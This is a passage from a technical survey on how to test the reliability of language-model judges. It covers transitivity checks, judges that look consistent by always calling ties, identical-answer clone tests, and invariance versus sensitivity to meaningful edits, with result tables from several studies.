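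The other measure, soft non-transitivity deviation, uses the probabilities themselves. It is based on the Bradley-Terry model, in which each answer has a strength and the difference between two strengths gives the log-odds of preferring one to the other. The log-odds of preferring X to Z must therefore equal the sum of those for X over Y and Y over Z. If the judge prefers X to Y and Y to Z with probability 0.73 each, it should prefer X to Z with probability 0.88. The deviation measures how far the observed probabilities are from such predictions, averaged over the three pairs. If the observed probability for X over Z were 0.60, the deviation would be higher, even though the three verdicts would still form a ranking.

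| Chatbots compared | GPT-4-Turbo: violations | Deviation | GPT-3.5-Turbo: violations | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gaps between all three | 3.98% | 0.112 | 21.37% | 0.265 |
| Best one well ahead, other two close | 5.96% | 0.134 | 22.48% | 0.259 |
| Best two close, third well behind | 3.98% | 0.122 | 22.86% | 0.263 |
| All three close | 8.45% | 0.143 | 20.87% | 0.263 |

With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, transitivity violations roughly doubled when the three chatbots were closely matched. GPT-3.5-Turbo had a high violation rate whichever chatbots it compared, probably because it could hardly distinguish their answers. On over 96% of prompts, at least one of its three preferences reversed when the two answers swapped positions.

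Most of these violations involve ties. Without the tie band, GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate falls to between 0.25% and 1.99%, and on the closest chatbots it is lower than GPT-4-Turbo's (1.99% against 2.86%). Coin flips would make 25% of triples cyclic, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's remaining preferences after averaging the orders must follow something stable. Xu and colleagues suspect fixed biases, such as a preference for long answers. By this measure, GPT-3.5-Turbo looks about as transitive as GPT-4-Turbo, even though it was worse at telling answers apart.

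Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is not the only cause of non-transitivity, but the evidence for another cause is weak. When GPT-4-Turbo compared the most closely matched chatbots, it violated transitivity on 68 prompts, and on 67 of them at least one preference changed when the order of the answers was swapped. Asking the judge to reason before choosing made it more consistent under swaps but raised the number of violations from 68 to 153, so a judge can improve on one consistency check while getting worse on another.

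### Replacing the fixed baseline

The violations on individual prompts mostly averaged out, and the overall win rates across 20 chatbots contained no cycles. The choice of baseline still affected the ranking, and only 20% of the chatbots kept the same rank under all 20 possible baselines.

As a remedy, Xu and colleagues propose a round-robin tournament, in which the judge compares every chatbot with every other and a Bradley-Terry model turns the results into a ranking. The number of comparisons grows quickly, because each new chatbot has to face all the existing ones. They therefore also propose a smaller tournament that matches each new chatbot with a few opponents of similar strength, about five for a field of 20. This performed almost as well as the full round-robin.

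They compared the resulting rankings with human votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between anonymous chatbots:

| Correlation with the human ranking | Fixed baseline | Round robin |
|---|---|---|
| No correction for length | 0.814 | 0.854 |
| Correction for length | 0.950 | 0.964 |

The tournament helped, but correcting for answer length helped far more. This makes sense if much of the judge's error was a preference for long answers, because that preference needn't produce cycles.

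Both judges date from 2023, but later models also produce cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences between long answers, reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. It excludes some triples that cannot form a cycle, so these rates are higher than they would be over all triples.

### Low averages and bad documents

An average can hide a few items on which a judge is very inconsistent. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) took 30 SummEval documents with eight summaries each and had four judges (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Mistral Small 3.1) compare every pair of summaries three times. The judges had to choose A or B separately for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

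On average, between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples were cyclic, depending on the judge and criterion, but between 33% and 67% of documents contained at least one cycle. Part of this difference arises because each document has 56 triples, though Gupta and Kumar present the high share of documents with cycles as a serious problem that the averages conceal. A rate of 0.8% gives about one cycle for every two documents. If cycles occurred independently at that rate, 36% of documents would have at least one, and the actual figure for Llama on coherence was 33%.

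Mistral's results on coherence are better evidence that cycles are concentrated in a few documents. If cycles were independent, its rate of 4.1% would produce at least one in about 90% of documents, but only half had one. Some clustering is inevitable, because one reversed verdict can create several cycles. In the worst document, though, 17 of the 56 triples were cyclic, more than the 14 expected from random verdicts. A tester should look at the counts for individual documents as well as the average.

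Gupta and Kumar also tried to repair the rankings by reversing the fewest verdicts needed to remove all cycles. They compared the repaired rankings of the eight summarisation systems on coherence with the human ranking, using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Compared with simply counting wins, repair raised tau from 0.571 to 0.643 for Llama, lowered it from 0.714 to 0.643 for GPT-4o-mini, and left it unchanged for the other two judges. Each change amounts to one pair out of 28 switching order. Repair did not consistently improve agreement with people, because there is usually more than one way to break a cycle and the verdicts don't show which is right.

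### SAGE

The paper *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* combines the order swap and the transitivity check in a test suite called SAGE. It has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares all 15 pairs in both orders, so it gives 30 verdicts per question. SAGE computes two scores:

- Intra-pair instability is the flip rate over the 15 pairs, counting moves to or from a tie.
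- Total order violation is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that someone would have to change to make them all fit one ranking, with ties allowed.

In the easy set, the six answers come from models of very different ability. In the hard set, all six come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they are much closer in quality. The paper tested 13 models and had 20 graduate students judge a sample of 50 questions.

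| Judge | Easy: instability | Easy: changes needed | Hard: instability | Hard: changes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 1.09 | 0.250 | 4.08 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.143 | 2.16 | 0.436 | 6.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.221 | 3.41 | 0.573 | 8.87 |
| Graduate students | 0.145 | 2.24 | 0.332 | 6.52 |

Every pair that flips requires at least one change, so the number of changes can't be lower than 15 times the instability. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard set, that minimum is 3.75 and the total is 4.08, so the number of changes mostly repeats the result of the order swap. A tester measuring circularity should report how far the total exceeds the minimum, which here is 0.33 changes per question.

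The human figures are not directly comparable with the models' figures. Different students judged the two orders of each pair, so that no one would remember an earlier choice. The human scores therefore include disagreement between people, while each model's scores reflect only its own inconsistency. The paper treats the results as evidence that human annotation is an unreliable standard. That is fair for labels from a single annotator, but the results don't show that a person is less self-consistent than Gemini.

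The judges became more consistent when they wrote one rubric for each question and applied it to every pair. Instability fell by 16.1% and the number of changes by 11.0%. This suggests that some contradictions arise because a judge applies different criteria to different pairs.

SAGE's second score also sets a minimum on the number of mistakes, provided the correct verdicts form a ranking. On the hard set, at least 4.08 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 30 verdicts per question must be wrong on average, or about 14%. SAGE's scores also correlated with error rates on labelled benchmarks. However, a low second score doesn't guarantee few mistakes, because a judge that ranked all six answers in reverse order would get all 30 verdicts wrong, yet those verdicts would need no changes to form a ranking.

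### How a good judge can violate transitivity

If several answers are equally good and the judge has to choose, its choices may be close to random, and up to about a quarter of the triples will be cyclic. Allowing ties creates a different problem. Suppose three essays deserve 60, 62 and 64 points, and a judge can only detect differences of three points or more. It will call the first two a tie and the last two a tie, but prefer the third essay to the first. This violates transitivity, although the judge has done as well as its precision allows.

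Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, found that nearly all violations consisted of two ties and a preference. Six judges compared 200 school texts for readability and 200 student essays for quality, and the researchers counted order flips as ties. This pattern made up between 3.6% and 29.3% of triples, while true cycles rounded to 0.0% for every judge. Violations and order flips had a correlation of 0.93.

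A judge could violate transitivity often and still rank texts about as well as a more consistent judge. On the readability texts, 27.2% of Gemma 3 4B's triples violated transitivity, compared with 10.7% of GPT-5.4-nano's, but their rankings had similar correlations with the teachers' ranking (0.68 and 0.69). Gemma was indecisive about close pairs but got enough of the distant pairs right to produce a similar ranking. Across all the judges and both collections, judges with lower violation rates tended to produce better rankings (a correlation of −0.61), but with only 12 data points this could be chance.

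A judge can even make a true cycle without any noise. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, give an example with three criteria:

| Answer | Rigour | Vividness | Richness |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Best | Middle | Worst |
| Y | Middle | Worst | Best |
| Z | Worst | Best | Middle |

If the judge prefers whichever answer wins on two of the three criteria, it prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. This is the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century, with criteria in place of voters. Each verdict follows from the rule, and the fault, if there is one, lies in a construct defined without specifying how to weigh the criteria.

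### Why a bad judge can pass

Any judge that ranks answers by a single number is free of cycles. The proof takes two lines:

1. Let f(X) be the number for answer X, and let the judge prefer the answer with the higher number.
2. If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then f(X) > f(Y) > f(Z), so f(X) > f(Z) and it prefers X to Z.

The number could be the answer's quality, but it could equally be its length or how many times it contains the letter e. The converse also holds. If a judge compares every pair without ties and makes no cycles, its verdicts form a ranking, and we can number the answers by their place in it. Passing the check therefore shows that some ranking explains the verdicts, but not what the ranking measures. (A judge that always calls a tie passes too.)

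Mistral came close to this in Gupta and Kumar's experiment. On coherence, about 96% of its triples were free of cycles, compared with the 75% expected from coin tosses. But its ranking of the eight systems had a tau of only 0.071 with the human ranking, so it ordered 15 of the 28 pairs as people did, while coin tosses would average 14.

Transitivity doesn't guarantee a stable ranking either. Pokharel and colleagues describe a procedure that shuffles the answers at random and then reports every comparison according to that order. It never produces a cycle, but its ranking changes on every run. They found a milder mismatch between transitivity and stability when three models ranked homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. Llama consistently produced the fewest cycles, while Qwen's rankings agreed most between runs.

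A pointwise judge always passes this check, because sorting answers by score can't produce a cycle. Its scores may still contradict its own pairwise choices. In SAGE, GPT-5-Chat preferred the answer it had scored higher on 78% of pairs in the easy set but only 42% in the hard set, although tied scores may explain part of the gap.

Training a judge to be more transitive may also do little for its accuracy. Yu and colleagues trained small judges on verdicts from a larger model, Qwen2.5-Max, using either all the verdicts or only those left after removing the roughly 20% that conflicted with a consistent ranking. They measured the share of answers in a circular group, where a chain of preferences or ties leads from each answer to every other and back. This share is much higher than a cycle rate. In the four-answer example above, half the triples are cyclic, but all four answers belong to one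 circular group. Filtering lowered the share from 64.3% to 50.5%, while agreement with human verdicts rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%.

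## Judges that are consistent because they do not discriminate

Suppose a judge ignores the answers and calls every comparison a tie. Its verdict stays the same on every run, in either order and under any wording, and it never produces a cycle. It would look perfectly consistent on the checks described so far, although its verdicts contain no information about the answers. This is degenerate consistency, which comes from not discriminating between answers.

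### What the formulas give for a judge that always ties

Yagubyan measures instability over N repeated runs as

1 − (count of the most common verdict) / N

A tie counts as a verdict, so N ties in N runs give 1 − N/N, or 0.

SAGE, the test suite from *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, codes a win for the first answer as 1, a win for the second as −1 and a tie as 0. If y(X, Y) is the verdict when X comes first, a pair is unstable when

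y(X, Y) ≠ −y(Y, X)

A judge that calls every comparison a tie gets an instability score of 0, because its verdicts on each pair agree in both orders (0 = −0). It also scores 0 on SAGE's second measure, the number of changes needed to make the verdicts fit one ranking, because a ranking with all six answers tied already fits all 30 verdicts.

A judge that gives every answer 4 out of 5 also passes consistency checks. Its scores don't vary between runs or after edits, and ranking answers by score can't produce a cycle. *TrustJudge* (2025) counts a conflict when the scores and the direct comparison favour different answers, or when only one of them shows a tie. This judge therefore has no conflicts if it also calls every direct comparison a tie.

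A hedged middle score is a milder case. A judge may assess an answer as well argued but probably wrong in one run, and as correct but badly written in another. If it gives 3 out of 5 both times, the scores agree perfectly and hide the disagreement. Counting scores within one point of each other as agreement makes this worse, because a judge that always gives 3 then agrees with every score from 2 to 4. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that yes-or-no verdicts can also hide instability, since a judge that becomes much less confident may still answer yes.

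### Wide ties and coarse scales

Few real judges give the same verdict for everything, but some common choices push them in that direction, such as a prompt that makes ties too easy. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) studied judges that favour answers with citations and source labels. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the cited version in 85.8% of comparisons on one set of pairs, although both versions had the same content. They then wrote increasingly strict instructions to ignore citations.

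The strict instructions removed the bias but also much of the judges' ability to tell answers apart. In one set of 100 pairs, both answers reached the correct conclusion, but the cited one left out or weakened a necessary supporting step. Two annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the complete answer 100% of the time with the plain prompt, 71.5% with the second-strictest and 11% with the strictest. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 100% to 2%. Almost all the changed verdicts became ties.

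This happened partly because the judges followed their instructions. The second-strictest prompt put correctness first, and both answers were correct. The strictest prompt was a stress test that required ties. But a team that adds such an instruction to remove a bias may not notice that its judge now discriminates less between answers. A test with obvious errors would not reveal the change, because the judges still chose correctly at least 93% of the time when one answer was plainly wrong.

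Zhao and colleagues recovered most of the lost ability with a two-step method. The judge first converts each answer into a record of its conclusion and supporting steps, without the citation formatting, and then compares the records. This brought the rate of correct choices back up to at least 96.5%, but cost more than five times as much as a single call. In the first step, the judge also records missing support explicitly, so part of the judging may already happen there.

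Judges that give numeric scores can produce ties even without a tie option. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score chatbot answers from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values and gave equal scores to 66.5% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt, so a long scale doesn't guarantee fine distinctions. The choice of range also affects scores. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that narrow and shifted ranges often caused some of the largest changes.

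Scores can also cluster at one end. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), a study of research-level mathematics, two Qwen judges gave most solutions close to 10 out of 10, while two GPT-OSS judges used much more of the scale. The Qwen scores would look stable if a tester counted scores within one point of each other as matching, but they would not help much in choosing between solutions.

A judge that gives many answers the same score can look good or bad depending on how ties are counted. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores of 12 judges with GPT-4's preferences. On a scale of 1 to 5, InternLM2.5 20B scored the preferred answer higher in only 16.9% of pairs and gave both answers the same score in 69%. Counting ties as correct therefore raises its agreement with GPT-4 from 16.9% to 85.9%.

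### Missing pairs and unreadable replies

Dropping the pairs that flip also makes a judge look consistent, because every remaining pair is consistent by construction. The flip rate therefore has to be calculated on the full set. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) keeps the flipped pairs but picks their winners at random. This is fair to both answers, but the judge's verdicts can no longer be told apart from the random picks in the final list of winners, so the paper rightly measures position bias separately.

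Leaving out ties has a similar effect on agreement with people. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 84.9% of the human labels, but its Cohen's kappa was only 0.511. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement. Chance alone could explain it only if the expected chance agreement were 0.69, but three equally common verdicts give 0.33. The 84.9% excludes pairs that people called a tie, and kappa apparently includes them, so ties probably explain much of the gap.

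Unreadable replies are easier to overlook, because the software may replace them with a default verdict. *LaoBench* (2025), a benchmark for the Lao language, repeats the request once and records a tie if the second reply is also unreadable. A tie favours neither system, but a judge that never gave a readable reply would seem perfectly consistent, because all its verdicts would be recorded as ties.

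*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports this kind of problem in its own experiment. Pairs of judges debated which of two answers was better, with up to three rounds of rebuttal. The software recorded A if a first-round reply was unreadable and kept the previous verdict if a later one was. When Qwen3-1.7B debated the much stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 31.7 percentage points between the first round and the final verdict.

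Debate may have caused that gain, but the default verdicts could have caused some of it. If many first-round replies were unreadable, the starting accuracy would partly reflect how often A happened to be correct, and any later readable reply could look like a change of verdict. Similarly, a judge whose later replies were all unreadable would appear to keep the same verdict. The software did not save the raw replies or record which ones it failed to read, so nobody can work out how often this happened. The paper therefore treats the gains as suggestive only, and recommends reporting the share of readable replies and the fallback rule, and saving every raw reply.

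Refusals should be counted separately from verdicts, because otherwise a judge that refused every request would have perfect agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 24.7% of the requests in one JudgeSense task, which used medical passages about COVID-19. Bellibatlu and colleagues excluded refusals from the agreement score and reported them separately.

### Why forcing a choice is no simple cure

Reducing ties is an obvious remedy and sometimes works. When Landesberg had GPT-5 compare pairs of answers directly instead of scoring each answer separately, the tie rate fell from 59.8% to 3.9%. Direct comparison was 78.5% accurate on the 3,662 pairs where the separate scores had tied but the reference labels favoured one answer. GPT-5 could evidently detect differences that its separate scores had missed. The prompt still allowed ties, so the result supports comparing answers side by side rather than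 forcing a choice.

Breaking ties doesn't always recover information. When Girrbach and colleagues changed the scale from 1–5 to 1–10, Llama 3 70B had fewer ties. The share of pairs it ranked correctly rose by 11.1 percentage points, and the share it ranked incorrectly rose by 4.3. For InternLM2.5 20B, the increases were 17.4 and 17.8 points, so the new distinctions were no better than chance.

If two answers are nearly equal, a forced verdict has to come from noise or something irrelevant. Noise shows up as disagreement between repeated runs, as it did in Yagubyan's close comparisons. But a judge that settles every close pair by length will look perfectly consistent. So forcing a choice can replace one kind of uninformative consistency with another. For this reason, *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* keeps a "no preference" option.

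Some judges prefer one of two equivalent answers even when they are allowed to call a tie. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 pairs of answers that met the same requirements in different words, and showed judges each pair in both orders. Llama 3.1 8B picked a winner every time, and in 58 pairs it chose the same position both times. Qwen2.5-14B chose the same position both times in 32 pairs and the same answer both times in another 27. An order-swap test would count those 27 as reliable preferences, although the answers were equal by the stated requirements.

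### Comparing an answer with itself

Usami and colleagues call a judge's preference between two identical answers "dark current", after the small current that a light sensor produces in complete darkness. A tester knows without gold labels that the only correct verdict on identical answers is a tie.

Their main study used 102 questions from RewardBench 2, a set of answers already labelled as better or worse. For each question, they ran two kinds of comparison:

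- In the clone test, the judge compared the better answer with an exact copy of itself. To pass, a judge had to show with statistical confidence that it preferred one copy less than 5% of the time.
- In the utility test, the judge compared the same answer with a worse one of similar length, in both orders. To pass, the lower confidence bound on its success rate had to be at least 75%, with ties counted as failures.

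Each judge used two prompts. With the neutral prompt, the judge had to choose the better answer but could declare a tie if the two answers were substantially equal. With the strict prompt, it could choose an answer only if that answer had a material advantage.

| Judge and prompt | Preferences between clones (of 102) | Better answer chosen (of 204) | Ties | Worse answer chosen | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
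| Qwen2.5-32B, neutral | 0 | 168 | 1 | 35 | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 0 | 120 | 67 | 16 | 53.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, neutral | 0 | 178 | 3 | 23 | 83.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, strict | 0 | 162 | 14 | 28 | 74.5% |

(One reply from Qwen2.5 under the strict prompt was invalid.)

Both judges passed the clone test with both prompts but failed the utility test with the strict prompt. A judge that always called a tie would do the same, with a success rate of 0%. The clone test detects invented preferences but can't show whether a judge notices real differences.

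The two failures differ. Most of Qwen2.5's correct verdicts became ties, but when it chose, it was right more often than before (88% against 83%). Someone who minds a wrong choice much more than a missing one might still want the strict prompt. Qwen3.6 missed the pass mark by only half a percentage point, but the strict prompt gave it more ties and slightly more wrong choices, so there is little reason to use that prompt with Qwen3.6.

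The tests can also disagree the other way. On the same questions, gpt-oss-120b with the neutral prompt chose the better answer 89% of the time but preferred one clone to the other in 2 of 102 cases (2%). The upper confidence bound on that rate was 6%, so the true rate could have been above 5%.

A judge may also pass on average while being weak in one area. In a larger study with 485 questions, a Qwen3.5 judge passed both tests with the strict prompt but chose the better answer only 37.7% of the time on questions about following precise instructions.

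Testers should analyse blank inputs separately from ordinary text. In an earlier experiment, Llama 3.1 8B called a tie on all 40 comparisons of identical ordinary answers but picked a winner on all 80 comparisons of empty or whitespace-only answers. Pooling these results gives a dark current of 67%, although the rate was 0% for ordinary answers and 100% for blank ones.

How researchers record unreadable replies also matters. Another judge, Devstral Small 2, wrapped 211 of its 612 replies in code formatting that the software didn't accept, and the researchers withheld its results. If they had recorded unreadable replies as ties, the judge would have appeared to call a tie on at least 166 of 204 real comparisons with the neutral prompt, and its unreadable replies to the clones would have counted as correct.

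### Measuring decisiveness

Four measures can detect a judge that doesn't discriminate, and all use verdicts already collected in an order-swap test. Once the verdicts are translated from positions back into answers, let p(v) be the share of all verdicts that are v, where v is X, Y or a tie.

- **Entropy** summarises the verdict distribution: H = −Σ p(v) × log₂ p(v). It is 0 bits if every verdict is the same and 1.58 bits if the three verdicts are equally common.
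- **Tie rate** is p(tie).
- **Stable decisions** are the share of all pairs in which the same answer wins in both orders. Pairs with ties stay in the denominator.
- **Corrected agreement** removes chance agreement, as Krippendorff's alpha does: (observed − expected) / (1 − expected). Observed agreement is the share of pairs with the same verdict in both orders, and expected agreement is Σ p(v)², from the judge's own verdict frequencies.

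The counts below are invented. Three judges compare the same 1,000 pairs in both orders, and in most pairs one answer really is better. The labels X and Y are assigned at random, so each judge picks them equally often.

| | Evasive judge | Cautious judge | Decisive judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie in both orders | 950 | 700 | 50 |
| Tie in one order only | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Same answer wins twice | 0 | 150 | 770 |
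| Each answer wins once | 0 | 50 | 130 |
| Raw consistency | 95% | 85% | 82% |
| Entropy (bits) | 0.19 | 1.06 | 1.31 |
| Tie rate | 97.5% | 75% | 7.5% |
| Stable decisions | 0% | 15% | 77% |
| Corrected agreement | −0.02 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

The evasive judge ranks first on raw consistency and last on the other four measures. For the cautious judge, expected agreement is 0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125² = 0.594, so corrected agreement is (0.85 − 0.594) / (1 − 0.594) = 0.63. The cautious judge also looks slightly more consistent than the decisive one until we leave out ties. Among pairs where a judge picks a winner in both orders, the cautious judge contradicts itself on 50 of 200 (25%) and the decisive judge on 130 of 900 (14%).

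None of these measures is enough alone. A judge that picks verdicts at random has nearly the maximum entropy. A judge that always picks the first position has an entropy of 1 bit after translation but 0 for the raw positions, so it helps to calculate both. Bellibatlu and colleagues checked the entropy of all 25 of their judges. The lowest value on any task was 0.881 bits, for a choice between two options, so none of the judges was consistent because it gave nearly everything the same verdict.

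Corrected agreement is undefined for a judge that always gives the same verdict, because the formula becomes 0/0. It can also be misleadingly low when one verdict is correct for the large majority of items. Zhao and colleagues had two people check 200 pairs for equivalence. The two people agreed on 92% of the pairs, and both called 183 pairs equivalent, but the formula above gives a corrected agreement below 0.1. A low value is a reason to check the verdict counts before rejecting the judge.

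### When the answers really are equal

A high tie rate is correct if most of the answers are equally good, so it matters which pairs the judge ties. In one of Zhao and colleagues' sets, the answers differed only slightly in how specific they were. At least one annotator called a tie on 96% of these pairs, and the judges tied 96% to 100% of them with the two middle-strength prompts.

In the set where one answer lacked a supporting step, people called a tie on only 9% of pairs. With the second-strictest prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called a tie on 42% of the pairs and DeepSeek V4-Flash on 33%. People had called a tie on just 12% of the pairs that Claude tied and 15% of those that DeepSeek tied, not far above the 9% for the whole set. The judges' ties were therefore only weakly related to whether people found the answers equal.

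Computer code allows a stricter check. Usami and colleagues wrote 96 pairs of programs that did the same thing in different ways, and confirmed this by running them on every permitted input. Three judges called a tie on all 96 pairs, in both orders and with both prompts. A judge that ignored the answers and always called a tie would get the same result. But when one program was faulty, Qwen3.8 chose the working one at least 95% of the time, and gpt-oss-120b did so every time.

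## Testing whether the judge notices real changes in quality

In a sensitivity test, the tester makes a small edit that improves or worsens an answer in a known way, then checks whether the judge's verdict changes accordingly. The edit might add a bug to a working program when testing a judge of code, or replace a date with a wrong one when testing a judge of factual accuracy. For medical advice, it might delete a needed warning, and for mathematics, it might break one step of a calculation.

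Knowing whether an edit made an answer better or worse takes the place of a gold label. The tester only needs to know that the original answer deserves a higher score than the worsened version, not whether it deserves 6 or 8 out of 10. A person or a mechanical check has to establish that the edit made the answer worse. If a language model decides this instead, the test only measures whether two models agree, and both may overlook the same things.

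### FBI, an early benchmark

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of this kind called FBI. GPT-4-Turbo answered 500 prompts and then planted flaws in its answers, such as a misspelling, a negated fact or a wrong unit. Students checked every flawed version and kept those that deserved a lower score. The benchmark has 1,884 flawed answers and 516 harmless rewrites.

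The five judges, all from 2024 or earlier, missed more than half of the flaws on average. GPT-4-Turbo's results also show why the harmless rewrites are necessary. The table gives the share of answers whose score changed.

| Edit | Plain prompt | Prompt with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless rewrite | 29% | 4% |
| Flaw in the writing | 43% | 15% |
| Factual error | 46% | 27% |
| Ignored instruction | 43% | 20% |
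| Reasoning error | 75% | 67% |

Doddapaneni and colleagues concluded that the simpler prompt was better at detecting flaws, but it mostly made the judge change its scores more often, whatever the edit. With that prompt, the score changed after 29% of the harmless rewrites. If we subtract each prompt's rate of score changes on harmless rewrites, the rubric prompt does better on factual errors (23 points against 17), ignored instructions (16 against 14) and reasoning errors (63 against 46), and slightly worse on writing.

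### Invariance and sensitivity as a pair

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, turn this into a formal profile with two numbers:

- **Invariance, S,** is the probability that the verdict stays the same after an edit that leaves the correct verdict unchanged.
- **Sensitivity, R,** is the probability that the verdict changes after an edit that changes the correct verdict.

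(They write that, to their knowledge, nobody had measured the second property in judges, but FBI had measured both two years earlier.)

A judge with a high S can have any R from 0 to 1, so no number of passed invariance tests can establish its sensitivity. To prove this, we can construct a judge for any values s and r between 0 and 1 that keeps its verdict with probability s after a harmless edit and changes it with probability r after a meaningful one. No edit is both harmless and meaningful, so we can set the two probabilities separately, and every combination of S and R is possible.

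A judge is useless if it always gives the same verdict (S = 1, R = 0) or changes its verdict after every edit (S = 0, R = 1). In FBI, Llama 3 70B came close to the second case when it compared answers with a reference. It gave full marks to only 13% of the harmless rewrites, though its rate for flawed answers, at most 5%, would look excellent on its own.

Averaging S and R into one score gives both useless judges 0.5. Unequal weights don't help, because they always give one of these judges more than 0.5. If S counts for 90% of the score, the judge that never changes its verdict gets 0.90, while the seven real judges in the paper's experiment would average 0.88.

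R − (1 − S) measures how much more often the verdict changes after a meaningful edit than after a harmless one. It is zero for both useless judges and for a judge that changes its verdicts at random, so Chen and colleagues go a little too far when they conclude that no single number can distinguish a valid judge from a broken one. But it doesn't show which kind of mistake a judge makes, so it should accompany S and R rather than replace them.

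Judges should also be compared at a similar S. Most judges can trade S for R or R for S, for example through a stricter pass mark or a different prompt, as happened with GPT-4-Turbo in FBI. A judge with a higher R at its default settings may therefore have a lower R than its rival when both are compared at the same S, whatever that S is. To avoid this problem, the researchers asked each judge for a grade instead of a verdict, set the cut-offs themselves, and compared the judges at cut-offs where S was at least 0.90.

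### Seven judges and overstated claims

The experiment tested whether judges notice when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Four kinds of edit widened the claim, for example from one basin to all basins or from "some" to "all". Three kinds strengthened it by deleting a hedge such as "may", deleting the conditions of the observation, or adding a word such as "substantially". Other edits were harmless and changed only the layout, register or order of clauses.

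Three people labelled all 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence had been edited. On average, two annotators agreed on 85% of the pairs. A majority confirmed the intended direction for 246 of the 288 meaningful edits, and the test used only those.

| Judge | S | R | R, wider claims | R, stronger claims | R − (1 − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 | 0.478 |
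| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 | 0.353 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 | 0.376 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 | 0.267 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 | 0.151 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 | 0.147 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 | 0.072 |
| Mean | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 | 0.264 |

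On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the meaningful ones. Even the most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, kept its verdict after more than 40% of the meaningful edits. None of the judges was a frontier model, so the averages may not apply to the strongest current judges.

The matching on S is loose. DeepSeek looks clearly more sensitive than GLM, but its verdict also changed after about nine of the 96 harmless edits, compared with two for GLM. The two judges are practically equal in the last column.

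All seven judges were more sensitive to wider claims than to stronger ones, by an average of 12.1 percentage points (95% interval: 5.2 to 18.9). Chen and colleagues had decided in advance to consider their hypothesis refuted if the gap was below 10 points, so the hypothesis narrowly passed.

The rate of changed verdicts varies more between individual kinds of edit than between the two groups. Judges changed their verdict after 44.5% of edits that strengthened a quantifier but only 21.0% of those that removed a hedge. Removing a condition, which counts as strengthening, changed the verdict more often (37.9%) than two of the four widening edits did. A team that wants to improve its judge should therefore look at the results for each kind of edit.

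Some of the paper's broader claims have no data behind them yet. The abstract says that prompting for accuracy has opposite effects on the two kinds of overstatement, but the paper later lists this as unmeasured. The researchers also expect majority votes and panels of judges to raise S without raising R, but they haven't tested this. The proof shows only that S and R can vary separately, not that votes or panels would have this effect.

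### How much a coarse scale can hide

A low R doesn't prove that a judge overlooked the edit, because the change may be too small to move the verdict. Suppose the quality of answers is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a perfect judge scores them from 1 to 5. Its scale has four boundaries, at 20, 40, 60 and 80. An edit that costs 6 points changes the score only if the answer was less than 6 points above a boundary, so R is 4 × 6/100, or 24%. A perfect pass-or-fail judge has only one boundary, so its R is 6%. In general, for edits smaller than one score level,

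R for a perfect judge = number of boundaries × loss of quality / range of quality

A perfect judge with a single cut-off would therefore reach the observed average of 0.319 if the typical edit lowered quality by about a third of the range. We don't know how much the edits lowered quality, because the annotators said which sentence claimed more, but not how much more. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that coarse verdicts could lower R. They planned a check with a finer scale but did not run it.

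The gap between wider and stronger claims has the same weakness. Both groups of edits changed the length of the sentence by about 5%, but length is a poor measure of the size of an overstatement. Deleting "may" could be a smaller exaggeration than changing "some" to "all".

A finer scale helps only if the judge can use it. GLM's grades allowed only two usable cut-offs, and Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its exact grade on only 41% of items, even at temperature 0. If coarse scores were the main problem in FBI, moving from a three-point to a five-point scale should have roughly doubled R, but it helped only slightly. GPT-4-Turbo also missed many flaws when it compared the original and flawed versions directly, which involves no score boundaries. With one of its best prompts, it failed to prefer the original in 42% of factual pairs and 64% of writing pairs.

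### What the judge sees, and what it treats as an error

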